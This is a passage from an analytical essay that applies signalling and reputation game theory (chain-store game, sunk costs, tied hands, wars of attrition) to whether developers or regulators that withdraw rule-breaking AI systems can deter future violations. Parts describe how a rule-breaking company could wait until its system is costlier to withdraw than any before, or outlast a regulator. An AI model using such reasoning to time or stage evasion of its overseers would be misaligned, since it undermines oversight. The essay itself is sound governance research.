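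*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) finds a similar pattern in a more general model. People in the model differ in their natural behaviour, meaning what they would do if nobody drew conclusions from it, and in how easily they can exaggerate. As the stakes rise, observers learn more about the ability to exaggerate and less about natural behaviour. For AI, that would mean learning which developers have spare models and plenty of money. Adding observers can also make the same acts less informative to the existing ones. A developer whose withdrawal impresses investors and regulators as well as challengers has more reasons to stage it.

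*Stakes and Signals* compares similar students in Brazil who took the same test either for school accountability, with little at stake, or for admission to top universities. The gap between richer and poorer students widened when more was at stake, which is consistent with wealthy families paying for test preparation, yet the scores became better predictors of how students did at college. Withdrawals could work similarly. A developer that loses little by withdrawing a system because it keeps a substitute ready will probably be able to do so again, which a challenger would want to know.

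### Sinking costs and tying hands

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly act that can make a threat believable in an international crisis, sinking costs and tying hands. A government sinks costs when it spends money up front, for example by mobilising troops. It ties its hands when it creates a penalty it will suffer only if it fails to follow through, for example by making a public promise that voters would punish it for breaking.

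In the one-round game, an irresolute overseer gets 0 from tolerating a defection and −1 from withdrawing the system. If it spends 3 beforehand, tolerating yields −3 and withdrawing −4, so it still prefers to tolerate. The spending can affect only what others believe about the overseer. If the overseer instead stakes 2 that it loses only if it tolerates a defection, tolerating yields −2 and withdrawing −1, so it withdraws. The stake makes it resolute, at least for this system, and it loses nothing if the challenger complies.

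In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff, whether they signal by tying their hands or by sinking costs. They do better on average by tying their hands, but this also makes war more likely. Similarly, an overseer that ties its hands may have to make a very harmful withdrawal because a challenger misjudged the overseer or a system failed by accident.

Sunk costs reveal resolve only if a resolute overseer finds them easier to bear or gains more from being believed. With Kreps and Wilson's payoffs, resolute and irresolute overseers gain equally when a challenger complies, so giving up money wouldn't distinguish them. If a donation to safety research were enough to convince challengers, an irresolute overseer would find it just as worthwhile as a resolute one. Withdrawing a system after a defection is more informative than an equally costly donation because only an irresolute overseer would rather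 have tolerated the defection.

An irresolute overseer that imitates a resolute one may even have more to gain from a withdrawal. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could convince rivals that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argue that sunk costs would work poorly as a signal, since an aggressive state has more to gain than a restrained one from being left alone until its AI is ready. They discuss reassurance rather than punishment, but the same could be true of an irresolute overseer if it also faced the most tempting challengers.

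A withdrawal only partly fits Fearon's definition of a sunk cost, because most of the loss comes after the system is withdrawn. The overseer gives up revenue and service each day, and can stop the loss by restoring the system. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, calls future costs of this kind instalment costs and notes that observers may doubt the sender will keep paying them. Quek adds reducible costs, which the sender pays in advance and recovers, at least in part, by carrying out the threat. For example, a government that builds bomb shelters spends money now but makes a later war less costly for itself. Similarly, a developer that pays for a fallback model makes a later withdrawal less costly.

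Quek tested all four on 1,707 American adults, who read about a country threatening war over territory. Each participant saw one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and rated from 0 to 6 how likely the country was to carry out its threat.

| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
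| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Low costs helped only when they were reducible. For the other three kinds, the low-cost threat scored slightly below the costless one, though the differences could be due to chance. This fits Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal can reveal a lack of resolve, and it suggests that a rollback may not impress anyone who knows that a full withdrawal was possible. Even a high instalment cost was not clearly better than no cost, which is a bad sign for withdrawals that the overseer can end at will.

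The comparison between kinds of cost is shaky, however. The four threats that carried no cost should have been equally credible, but their scores range from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording seems to have mattered about as much as the cost. Reducible costs also started from the lowest score and had the most room to rise. The participants were judging an imaginary dispute in which they had nothing to lose.

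A single act can fall into more than one category. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, notes that mobilising troops costs money whatever happens and also improves the chance of winning a war. Bluffing becomes possible again in a model that includes both effects. Similarly, an overseer might build a fallback that makes its threat look serious, and still back down when a challenger defects.

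### Published triggers, contracts and statutes

An overseer can try to tie its hands without withdrawing anything, most simply by publishing a trigger, a condition under which it promises to act. In 2023, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the four kinds of cost to AI and counted public commitments to test and evaluate models as tying hands. How strongly such a commitment binds an overseer depends on what the overseer would lose by going back on it.

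A developer may lose very little by going back on a public commitment. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks, used to include a pledge to stop training if AI reached a certain threshold, unless the company could be certain that the AI would be safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company replaced this pledge with more flexible responses. A board member wrote that the new system avoided "tying [ourselves] to the mast", and an executive said that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) calls the revision the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic's announcement of 24 February (Anthropic, 2026) described the policy as a "voluntary framework", and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic,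 2026) took effect less than five months later, on 8 July.

The pledge concerned training, so it isn't direct evidence of what Anthropic would do about a deployed system, but it shows that a developer can rewrite its own trigger when it becomes inconvenient. Publishing a trigger still has some value because outsiders can see when the developer backs away from it.

A contract adds a second party who can object. But customers are a poor choice, since they usually want the service to continue and would release the developer from a duty to cut them off. *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (Adolph and Wolfstetter, 1996) raises a similar doubt about firms that bind their managers to fight competitors, because the parties can typically renegotiate such contracts. It would be better to give the claim to someone who profits if the overseer fails to act. Patell and Guest discuss a related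 idea in which the United States would place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke its commitment. A developer could likewise put money in escrow and forfeit it if it left a misbehaving system online.

A statute is usually harder to change than a contract or a company policy. Patell and Guest stress that a state's intentions can shift when its personnel change or when the same people change their aims, so a signal about today's leaders may be out of date by the time it matters. An agency head who withdraws a system reveals something about that person, but a law also binds their successor. The law has to *require* withdrawal, though, because one that only permits it, like the EU's AI Act, leaves the regulator with the same choice as before.

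All three work only if the penalty is larger than the cost of withdrawing. A penalty of 2 changes the overseer's choice when withdrawing costs 1, but not when people have come to depend on the system and withdrawing costs 50. Patell and Guest describe the same difficulty for states, where penalties that look large today may be small compared with what powerful AI could bring. If a fallback cut the cost of withdrawing from 50 to 5, a penalty of 6 would be enough.

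If a binding statute requires withdrawal, even an irresolute overseer withdraws, so *m* is 1 and observers learn nothing about the overseer's preferences. They do learn that the statute works, which may matter more for deterrence.

### Commitments that outsiders see imperfectly

A commitment can deter a challenger only if the challenger knows about it. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight errors in observing a commitment can destroy its advantage. Suppose a developer can adopt an internal rule that forces it to withdraw a system after any serious breach, and outsiders hear about the rule from a source that is occasionally wrong. If outsiders are already sure that the developer has adopted the rule, they will dismiss a report to the contrary as a mistake. This belief is unstable because the developer can then skip the rule without losing anything.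 The belief that the developer has no rule is stable, because outsiders will dismiss any report of one and the developer gains nothing by adopting it.

Adolph and Wolfstetter apply the argument to the chain-store game. Their firm is tough because it chooses a binding plan at the start, not by nature, and challengers see that plan with a small chance of error. An irresolute firm can announce the same plan just as easily, so the announcement doesn't show which kind of firm is making it. In the last market where the plan calls for a fight, an irresolute firm would give way because later challengers will enter regardless. Until then it has copied the tough firm, so the challenger has learned nothing about which one it faces and enters. The tough firm gains nothing from that fight and drops it from the plan, and the same reasoning then removes each earlier fight. Every challenger therefore enters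 and the firm never fights, as in Selten's original argument, even though everyone sees all past actions perfectly.

This result depends on excluding strategies in which players randomise. van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, show that Bagwell's game always has another equilibrium, with some randomising, in which the first mover keeps nearly all of its advantage when errors are rare. But Schlag and Oechssler (2001), in *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage?*, simulated how players might learn over time and found that the outcome without an advantage often survives. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* tested four levels of signal quality in the laboratory and found no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players.

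A complete collapse is probably too pessimistic a conclusion, but a reputation for resolve does require challengers to believe that some overseers are resolute for reasons other than the effect on challengers, such as conviction or an existing legal obligation. Rules that outsiders can check directly would also avoid the problem. A withdrawal is easier for outsiders to check than an internal rule because users notice when a system is gone.

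### A checklist for judging a withdrawal

The questions below are all ways of estimating *m*, but the answer to one can change how much another matters. For example, if the overseer had no choice but to withdraw the system, a high cost is no evidence of its resolve.

- Trigger: Did a specific defection prompt the withdrawal, and had the overseer said beforehand that it would act in such a case? An overseer that picks its own moment can wait until withdrawing is cheap.
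- Cost: What did the overseer lose after subtracting the customers who moved to its other products and the computing it saved? Harm to users counts only as far as the overseer cares about it or pays for it.
- Who chose it: Could the overseer have refused? If a court or another agency forced its hand, the reputation belongs mainly to them.
- Duration: How long did the overseer *expect* the system to be gone when it decided? A pause that unexpectedly drags on is weaker evidence than a withdrawal that the overseer meant to be permanent, unless it had chances to end the pause and refused them.
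- Reversal: If the system came back, had the overseer's stated condition been met, or had the complaints become too loud?
- Stated reason: Would an irresolute overseer have given the same explanation? As Slantchev notes, if a statement were enough to convince an opponent, resolved and unresolved leaders alike would make it. An overseer that says it acted on principle therefore adds little, while one that admits it was saving money is probably telling the truth.

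## Does a withdrawal at low stakes predict one at high stakes?

Punishing by withdrawal is easiest for an overseer while few people depend on the system, but the overseer most needs challengers to believe its threat later, when many people depend on it. What makes an overseer resolute determines whether an early, easy withdrawal makes the later threat more believable.

Kreps and Wilson's resolute monopolist prefers fighting in every market, and all the markets in their game are the same size. If we assume that it would fight in a market of any size, a reputation built at low stakes carries over completely to high stakes. Once observers think there is a 60% chance that an overseer is resolute in this sense, they expect it to punish with a probability of at least 60%, whether the loss from withdrawal would be 1 or 50.

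Most overseers probably have a limit on how much they would give up to punish a defection. A developer might give up a week's revenue but not a year's. An overseer's maximum price is the most it would give up to withdraw a system if the overseer had no reputation to protect. A withdrawal at cost *c* shows only that this maximum is at least *c*. An overseer with a maximum of 10 is resolute towards a system that costs 5 to withdraw and irresolute towards one that costs 50.

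### How far a reputation stretches if resolve has a price

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the share of overseers who would accept a loss greater than *x* to withdraw a system is proportional to 1/*x*ᵅ. If α is 1, a tenth as many overseers would accept a loss ten times larger. If α is 0.5, about a third as many would.

After a withdrawal at cost *c*, the chance that the same overseer would withdraw a system at a higher cost *C* is (*c*/*C*)ᵅ. A challenger complies if this chance is above *b*, as in the chain-store game. Deterrence therefore holds up to *C* = *c* · *b*^(−1/α). With *b* = ½, and stakes that triple every year, this gives:

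| α | Chance of a withdrawal at ten times the cost | Deterrence holds up to | How long the reputation lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 1.4*c* | 4 months |
| 1 | 10% | 2*c* | Under 8 months |
| 0.5 | 32% | 4*c* | 15 months |

If the punishment is milder and *b* is 5/6, as in an earlier example, the reputation in the middle row lasts only two months.

The overseer could renew its reputation with higher-cost withdrawals as the stakes rise. With α = 1, an overseer that has withdrawn a system at a cost of 1 would need five more withdrawals, at costs of just over 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, before it could deter a challenger whose withdrawal would cost 50. Those five would cost about 62 in total, more than the 50 they are meant to save. Few overseers would get that far, because only one in 50 of those willing to accept a cost of 1 would also accept a cost of 50.

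We don't know α for AI developers or regulators, and the true distribution may have a different shape. The results are much more favourable if a few overseers really would punish at any price. Suppose 5% would, and the maximum prices of the other 95% start at 1 and follow the rule with α = 1. A cheap withdrawal then achieves little more than before, but an expensive one achieves far more:

| Cost of the withdrawal | Deterrence holds up to, if every overseer has a maximum | Deterrence holds up to, if 5% have none |
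|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 10 | 14 |
| 10 | 20 | 42 |
| 19 | 38 | Any cost |

When withdrawal has a cost of 19, only one in 19 limited overseers would still withdraw, so half of all overseers that withdraw are unlimited. One very costly withdrawal can therefore be stronger evidence of resolve than many low-cost ones. This holds only if observers believe that unlimited overseers exist.

So far, each overseer has withdrawn a system only when it preferred to do so apart from any effect on its reputation. An overseer that also values looking tough at *V* will withdraw whenever the cost *c* is below its maximum plus *V*, so observers learn only that its maximum is at least *c* − *V*. For example, if an overseer pays 10 to withdraw a system and observers think the reputation was worth 6 to it, they can conclude only that its maximum is at least 4.

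The last challenger faces an overseer with no more reputation to protect. With α = 1 and *b* = ½, this challenger complies only if withdrawing its system would cost the overseer less than 8. The overseer has already made a withdrawal that cost 10, but it still can't deter a defection that would cost 10 to punish. If the reputation had been worth 10 or more, observers would have learned nothing from that withdrawal about the overseer's maximum.

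### Reputation depends on the hardest test so far

*Dynamic signaling with stochastic stakes* (Gryglewicz and Kolb, 2022) studies how a reputation develops when the cost of keeping it up varies. One example is an oil company that spends money on green projects. A strong company, one that really cares about the environment, always continues. A weak one continues only if the reputation is worth the money, and once it stops, everyone recognises it as weak. In 2020, when oil prices were low, Canadian oil companies cut nearly C$2 billion from environmental projects. A major investment fund said the cuts vindicated its decision to divest from the companies.

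In the model, everyone sees the current conditions, *x*, before the company decides whether to continue. A weak company's payoff from continuing rises with *x* and with its reputation *p*, the probability the market assigns to it being strong. If the company stops, the game ends and its payoff is 0. Gryglewicz and Kolb call *x* the "stakes", but continuing is expensive when *x* is low. Applied to AI, their low stakes correspond to an expensive withdrawal, whereas "low stakes" here means an inexpensive one.

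The solution depends on a threshold *L*(*p*), which falls as the company's reputation rises:

- If conditions are at or above *L*(*p*), a weak company continues for certain. Observers learn nothing, and its reputation stays the same.
- If conditions are between *L*(1) and *L*(*p*), a weak company randomises. If it continues, its reputation rises to the level at which the current conditions are exactly at the threshold.
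- If conditions are below *L*(1), a weak company stops for certain, so any company that continues must be strong.

At the threshold, a weak company is indifferent because its loss today equals the value of what it can expect later. For conditions *m* and reputation *p*, this means

*u*(*m*, *p*) + *dE* / (1 − *ds*) = 0.

Here *u* is the payoff from continuing today, *d* is the discount factor, and *s* is the chance that next period's conditions are at least as good as *m*. *E* is next period's expected payoff, counting only those conditions, because the company might as well stop if conditions are worse.

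Gryglewicz and Kolb work through an example in which the payoff is 5*x* + *p* − 5.8, the discount factor is 0.95 and conditions follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. The reputation that makes a weak company indifferent is then 5.8 − 5(*x* + 0.95*e*⁻ˣ). For a company that starts with a reputation of 0.10 and goes through four periods with invented conditions, the formula gives:

| Period | Conditions (*x*) | Weak company's loss if it continues | Chance that a weak company continues | Reputation after continuing |
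|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 100% | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.9 | 15% | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 100% | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 3.5 | 20% | 0.78 |

The company's reputation rises in the second and fourth periods, when continuing costs more than in any earlier period. It doesn't rise in the third, even though continuing costs more than it did in the first. Given the prior, the company's reputation depends only on the worst conditions it has persisted through, not on how many times it has persisted.

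Persistence also changes a weak company's own incentives, as the third period shows. With a reputation of 0.10, the company would have continued at *x* = 0.6 only 46% of the time. After persisting at *x* = 0.5, it has a reputation of 0.42, which is worth enough to it that it continues for certain. Gryglewicz and Kolb remark that a naive observer might suspect it of the sunk cost fallacy. Similarly, an irresolute overseer that has made one expensive withdrawal may become fully reliable whenever withdrawal costs less, which makes its threat credible in those cases even though its underlying preferences haven't changed.

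The strong company continues under any conditions, just as Kreps and Wilson's strong monopolist fights in every market. So even if resolute overseers would punish whatever the stakes, a withdrawal at low stakes is weak evidence of resolve, because irresolute overseers would have made it too. Gryglewicz and Kolb also consider companies of more than two types and expect the weaker ones to drop out first as conditions get worse. This resembles a model in which overseers differ in the largest loss they would accept in order to punish.

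If the fixed cost in the example falls from 5.8 to 5.5, persisting at *x* = 0.5 raises the company's reputation only from 0.10 to 0.12, because many more weak companies persist. Once the reputation reaches 0.75, a weak company persists under any conditions, so observers learn nothing more about it.

In another of their applications, the temptation to give up rises with the value at risk, which makes the case more like withdrawing an AI system. An online seller receives orders of varying value. An honest seller always delivers, but a dishonest one can keep the payment without delivering and lose its reputation. The seller's reputation depends on the most valuable order it has delivered, and a dishonest seller cheats only on orders worth more than that.

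An irresolute overseer would give way when a withdrawal would cost more than any it had made before. So a company that wants to break the rules would do best to wait until it has a system more valuable than any the overseer has withdrawn.

The analogy is imperfect because the oil company decides in every period whether to keep spending, and the seller shows its character with every order. An overseer has a decision to make only when the challenger defects, so its record covers only the defections it has faced.

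### When every system is more valuable than the last

In the basic model, the difficulty of withdrawing a system varies at random around a fixed average, so it becomes rare for a period to be harder than all the earlier ones. The tenth period has only a one-in-ten chance of being the hardest yet, and a reputation earned early applies to most later periods. But if each new AI system is harder to withdraw than the one before, the overseer's reputation always rests on easier withdrawals than the one it now faces.

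Gryglewicz and Kolb extend the model to conditions that persist. In each period, conditions stay the same with probability ρ and are otherwise redrawn from the same distribution. This has much the same effect as a lower discount factor. A weak company gives up sooner because bad conditions are likely to last, and a company that continues gains more reputation. If ρ is 1 and conditions never change, a weak company continues only when it makes no loss in the current period.

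This extension has no trend, however, because the long-run distribution is the same for every ρ. The result carries over to AI only in part. If high stakes today suggest that later stakes will also be high, an irresolute overseer has more reason to give way now, so withdrawing anyway is stronger evidence of resolve. But an overseer whose stakes keep rising can't look forward to better times, as Gryglewicz and Kolb's oil company can, when it could benefit from its reputation at little cost.

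In *Strategic Pricing in Volatile Markets*, Gryglewicz and Kolb (2023) model a firm that keeps its prices low so that a potential competitor will think it has low costs and stay out. Demand fluctuates and can trend up or down. Even with a trend, the firm's reputation depends on the lowest demand at which it has kept its prices low. When demand is low, the competitor is unlikely to enter soon, and a firm with high costs may decide that deterrence is no longer worth the lost profit.

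They cite a study of US airline routes by Jaske and Watkins as support. Among routes with the same current demand, established airlines charged more where demand had once been lower. This fits the idea that some had already stopped trying to deter competitors.

If demand grows steadily instead, it never reaches a new low, so the high-cost firm keeps pretending and the competitor learns nothing new. The competitor enters once demand is high enough, because the cost of entry is fixed while the profit from competing with a high-cost firm grows with the market. A firm with a better reputation can keep the competitor out for longer. An AI company would be in the competitor's position if its gain from breaking the rules grew with its market and its loss from a withdrawal didn't. In the chain-store game, *b* would rise, and the overseer would need a stronger reputation each year to keep the company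 compliant.

### When the benefits grow too

Rising stakes also give the overseer more reason to build a reputation, because deterring later systems becomes more valuable. Suppose all payoffs in the chain-store game, for the overseer and the challengers, grow by a factor of *g* with each new system. Each round of delay multiplies the value of a future payoff by *d* and growth multiplies it by *g*, so the overseer acts as if payoffs were constant and its discount factor were *dg*.

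Kreps and Wilson's limits then apply to *dg* instead of *d*. With *a* = 2, an irresolute overseer gives way at the first defection if *dg* is below one third, and their main solution holds if *dg* is above one half. The official in the earlier example has a one-in-four chance of still being in office at the next challenge, so *d* is 0.25, and with constant payoffs the official gives way. If payoffs triple between challenges, *dg* is 0.75 and the official punishes early defections to protect a reputation. Someone else will probably benefit from that reputation, but the official's one-in-four chance of using it is now worth three times as much.

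Growth in the stakes doesn't change which challengers the reputation deters. In the ten-system example with a prior of 0.1 and *b* = ½, the first seven systems comply, but the starting reputation is too weak to deter the last three. If payoffs triple each time, the first seven account for less than 4% of the total value of compliance. If payoffs double, they account for about 12%. The overseer's early toughness is worthwhile, but it mostly secures compliance from the low-stakes systems. A longer series would still leave the three largest undeterred.

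The result also depends on the benefits of withdrawal growing as fast as the losses it causes. As people come to depend on a system, the losses from withdrawing it can grow quickly even if the harm that compliance prevents doesn't.

Suppose *a* = 2, *d* = 0.6, and the benefit unit starts at 1 and grows by half with each system. In an endless series, perfect deterrence from the next system onwards is then worth 18 times the current benefit unit. If the cost of a withdrawal also starts at 1 and grows by half each time, withdrawing is always worthwhile for an overseer that can secure this deterrence. If the cost triples each time instead, it reaches 32 times the benefit unit by the sixth system, which is more than even perfect deterrence is worth. An irresolute overseer would therefore tolerate a defection by the sixth system at the latest. Earlier systems can foresee this, so the reputation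 may fail well before then.

Kreps and Wilson briefly discuss the case in which the overseer gains less from one compliant system than it loses from one punishment. Early systems in a long enough series still comply, but the end of the game gets more complicated, because the overseer has to deter several later systems to make up for one withdrawal. If it gains 2 from each compliant system and loses 50 from a withdrawal, it has to deter 25 systems to break even. There may not be that many left by the time AI systems are valuable enough for a withdrawal to mean such a large loss.

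An overseer could make each reputation last longer by maintaining fallbacks, which would slow the growth in costs. If costs rose by 50% a year instead of tripling, the reputation in the maximum-price example would last about 20 months instead of under eight.

### Faster growth attracts more imitators

The growth that encourages resolute overseers to withdraw systems early also encourages irresolute ones to imitate them. In *Gradualism in a principal-agent interaction*, Baghirov and Giritligil (2021) tested a similar effect in an online experiment. In each game, one participant, the principal, could hire another, the agent, for up to three periods. The computer picked green or blue, and the agent saw its pick before choosing a colour. The principal earned money if the colours matched and lost money if they didn't. One agent in ten was "good" and had the same payoffs as the principal. The other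 nine were "bad" and did best by choosing blue every time.

When the computer picked green, a bad agent could either choose blue and reveal that it was bad, or choose green and accept a loss to look good, like an irresolute overseer withdrawing a system. Baghirov and Giritligil ran one session of 20 people for each of four growth rates, and each person played 15 games. The table shows what bad agents did in the first period when the computer picked green, and what Bayes' rule implies about an agent that chose green.

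| Growth in payoffs per period | Bad agents that imitated good ones | Probability that an agent choosing green was good |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 53% |
| Doubling | 32% | 26% |
| Tripling | 49% | 18% |
| Quadrupling | 81% | 12% |

Faster growth made agents behave better at the start, but it also made their good behaviour much weaker evidence of character. In the final period, when the most money was at stake in the growing games, no bad agent chose green. Their early conduct did not predict their later conduct, partly because the stakes were higher and partly because the game was ending.

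The principals didn't adjust for bad agents imitating good ones. After seeing an agent choose green when the computer did, they put the probability that it was good at 43% on average, with no clear trend across growth rates. When an agent had revealed that it was bad, they still rehired it nearly two thirds of the time. Baghirov and Giritligil suggest that some principals were betting that the next colour would be blue, in which case a bad agent would also have earned them money. The exact percentages are uncertain because the principals weren't rewarded for stating accurate beliefs and each session had only nine bad agents.

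If real observers are as slow to discount early behaviour as students in an online game, an overseer could gain more from low-stakes withdrawals than the theory predicts. But a large AI company with lawyers and lobbyists would probably be harder to convince of the overseer's resolve.

### Starting small

Other research offers more hope that good conduct at low stakes can lead to good conduct at high stakes. *Starting Small and Renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) models a long partnership in which neither side knows whether the other intends to cooperate. The partners agree to start with small stakes and raise them as they learn about each other. *Starting Small and Commitment* finds, in a related model, that partners who intend to cooperate can soon be told apart from those who don't, and that two who do can cooperate however pessimistic they are at the start.

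Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson tested a two-stage version in the laboratory in *Building rational cooperation on their own*. In each stage, two players had tokens that they could keep or give to each other, and any tokens given tripled in value. Each player did better by keeping their own tokens, but both did better if both gave than if both kept. Each player had ten tokens in total, and the main question was how to divide them between the two stages.

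The theory assumes that some people will cooperate if they think their partner probably will too. Moving tokens to the second stage makes cooperation in the first less risky and a cooperative second stage worth more. But it also leads more people who plan to betray their partner later to cooperate at first, so early cooperation becomes a weaker signal. *Starting Small* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, 2016), an earlier version of the study, warns that too small a first stage turns cooperation into cheap talk.

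In five sessions, each with 22 people playing 20 games, the computer randomly chose how to split the tokens between the two stages. Players earned the most when about 64% of the tokens were in the second stage, making it a little less than twice as large as the first. In three new sessions, players proposed the splits and the computer picked one of the two proposals. The best split was almost the same, with 66% in the second stage.

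As players gained experience, more of them put over half of the tokens in the second stage. In the two new sessions with 20 games, 36% did so, on average, during the first six games and 54% during the last six. In the third new session, which had 40 games, the share rose from 45% to 64%.

Choosing the split also seemed to help. In the last ten games of each 20-game session, players who chose their own splits earned about 10% more than players with random splits. For fairly even splits, with 40% to 60% of the tokens in the second stage, the difference was about 19%. Andreoni and colleagues think players learned something about their partner from the choice of split itself. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing, because more cooperative people may have preferred even splits.

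### Why threats may not build up like trust

An overseer could try to copy this by withdrawing small systems first and larger ones later, but it would have less control over the stakes. Partners can keep the stakes low until they are satisfied with each other, whereas the stakes of a withdrawal rise as customers adopt a system, whether or not the overseer has shown resolve. The challenger also chooses when to defect, so it can comply while the stakes are low and break the rules once a withdrawal would mean a larger loss than any the overseer has shown it will accept.

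Trust also leaves a record each time it succeeds. When two partners cooperate at medium stakes, both see it and can move on to higher ones. When a threat succeeds, the challenger complies and the overseer doesn't have to act. An overseer that deterred every defection for five years would therefore enter the sixth with a record of withdrawals from when its systems were much less valuable, and it could update that record only if someone defected.

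The rewards differ as well. In the laboratory game, larger stakes made mutual cooperation more profitable, which gave people who wanted to cooperate more reason to do so. A larger withdrawal hurts the overseer more, and the overseer's only compensation is whatever it gains from later challengers. Andreoni and colleagues could also rely on a fairly large number of people who like to cooperate when others do. It isn't clear that many developers or regulators similarly like to punish at a loss to themselves.

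An overseer has some control over how quickly the stakes rise. A regulator could limit how many hospitals adopt a system until the developer has switched it off for a day in those that already use it. This would show how large the losses from a withdrawal are and whether the fallback works, and it wouldn't require a defection. But a planned one-day outage causes only small losses and the developer knows when it will end, so it is weak evidence that anyone would keep the system off for a year.

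## When does punishing to build a reputation fail or do harm?

In the models so far, the overseer can usually punish as often as it likes, the challenger has no reputation of its own to defend, and the overseer withdraws only systems that broke the rules. Where these assumptions fail, the overseer may take a loss by withdrawing a system and deter nobody, and the withdrawal can even make later defections more likely.

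### Running out of means to punish

Withdrawing one AI system can use up resources the overseer needs to withdraw the next. A regulator has a limited number of lawyers and engineers, and a developer may have only one spare model to move its customers to. Treisman (2004), in *Rational Appeasement*, shows that when resources are limited, conceding to one challenger can deter the next one better than fighting would.

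Treisman's model has a central power and two challengers, here a regulator and two developers. The regulator demands something from each developer in turn, such as an expensive safety measure. If a developer refuses, the regulator can concede or fight, and a fight does equal damage to both sides. A regulator that fights gets what it demanded if it is strong and nothing if it is weak. The first fight also weakens the regulator, so even a strong one would gain less from a second.

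Suppose each side loses 1 in a fight, the demand is worth 1.5, and a first fight halves what the regulator can get from a second. Developers think there is an 80% chance that the regulator is strong. A strong regulator that fights the first developer gains 0.5. It would then lose 1 to get 0.75 by fighting the second, so it doesn't fight again, and the second developer refuses too. If it concedes to the first developer instead, it can still profit from fighting the second. The second developer expects to lose 2 by refusing (80% of 2.5) and 1.5 by complying, so it complies. In total, the regulator earns 1.5 by conceding to the first developer and 0.5 by fighting it.

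Because strong regulators concede here as well, a concession isn't evidence of weakness, and weak regulators can safely copy it. With the same 80% chance and a fighting cost of 1, Treisman's conditions give:

| A first fight divides later gains by | Fighting the first developer can reliably deter the second if the demand is worth | Conceding to the first can deter the second if the demand is worth |
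|---|---|---|
| 1 (no weakening) | 1 to 4 | Exactly 1 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 to 2.4 | 1 to 2.4 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 to 1.7 | 1 to 3 |
| 2 | No value | 1 to 4 |

With a fighting cost *k*, a weakening factor *f* and a probability *p* that the regulator is strong, fighting reliably deters only if the demand is between *fk* and *fkp* / (*f* − *p*). No demand meets this condition once *f* is above 2*p*. Conceding deters only if the demand is between *k* and the smaller of 2*fk* and *kp* / (1 − *p*). Part of the last column in the table's third row holds only if the second developer doesn't take a fight as proof of strength. The last column in the bottom row holds whatever the second developer infers.

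Treisman finds that if the regulator can choose how much to demand, the most it can get from a developer is lower when the developer loses less by fighting. This is awkward for AI policy, because a company rich enough to easily absorb a withdrawal would face lighter demands, and other companies would have a reason to become equally hard to hurt.

Treisman illustrates the argument with two empires. Britain gave way to the United States over a Venezuelan border dispute in 1895–96, but France didn't take this as weakness. It backed down two years later when Britain mobilised its navy over Fashoda, in Sudan. Spain under Philip IV fought repeatedly to protect its reputation. Its campaigns in Italy forced it to cut funding for its forces in the Netherlands from 39 million florins in 1621–25 to 29 million in 1626–30, and the Dutch stepped up their attacks. Treisman doesn't offer these cases as tests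 of the model, and both empires' fortunes had many other causes.

Conceding also has a drawback, because the first developer foresees the concession and always defects. The argument for conceding is weaker for an overseer with many small systems to police, because no single fight uses up much of its resources. Fighting may also leave an overseer stronger, and Treisman acknowledges that conceding is never an equilibrium in that case. For example, a first withdrawal could leave a regulator with a favourable court ruling and experienced staff, and a developer with a fallback that it has used in practice.

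Levine and Ohanian (2024), in *When to Appease and When to Punish*, give another reason to hold back. In their model, a challenger can make a small attack and then a larger one. Some challengers will make the small attack whatever happens and then try to stop. The defender commits in advance to punishments and suffers a loss if it breaks the commitment. If that loss is large enough, the best plan can be to ignore the small attack and punish only the large one. This deters anyone who was planning both attacks, and the defender avoids the losses from punishing challengers that would have stopped anyway.

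For an overseer, the small attack might be a minor breach that could have been an accident. By waiting, the overseer can see whether it happens again. But this plan relies on a threat that is hard to take back. If a weak defender could easily break its commitment, and punishing is much easier for a strong one, the strong defender can do better by punishing the small attack to show that it is strong. A developer that can rewrite its own policy is probably closer to this second case.

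### When the challenger has a reputation too

A large AI developer may deal with the same regulator for decades, so it also benefits from looking stubborn. Kreps and Wilson study this case with a version of the chain-store game in which the overseer is uncertain about the challenger too. The challenger might gain from defecting even if punishment is certain. An ordinary challenger can imitate one that does by continuing to defect despite being punished, hoping the overseer will give in first.

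The result is a war of attrition. Kreps and Wilson solve a version in continuous time, in which a side that gives in reveals that it was bluffing and loses the rest of the game. Which side is likelier to give in at the start depends on both reputations. With the payoffs used earlier (*a* = 2 and *b* = ½), the two sides are evenly matched when the regulator's reputation for resolve equals the square of the developer's reputation for stubbornness:

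| Regulator's reputation | Developer's reputation | Who may give in at once | Chance that it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | Developer | 68% |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | Developer | 86% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | Developer | 29% |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | Regulator | 60% |

If neither side gives in at once, each keeps fighting and may give in at any moment. A regulator that holds out for another week suffers another week of conflict, and the chance that the developer gives in during that week is just large enough to make up for it. The same is true for the developer. An irresolute regulator and an ordinary developer therefore each gain nothing, on average, from the rest of the game. The two sides' combined losses from the fight are, on average, as large as what the winner gets.

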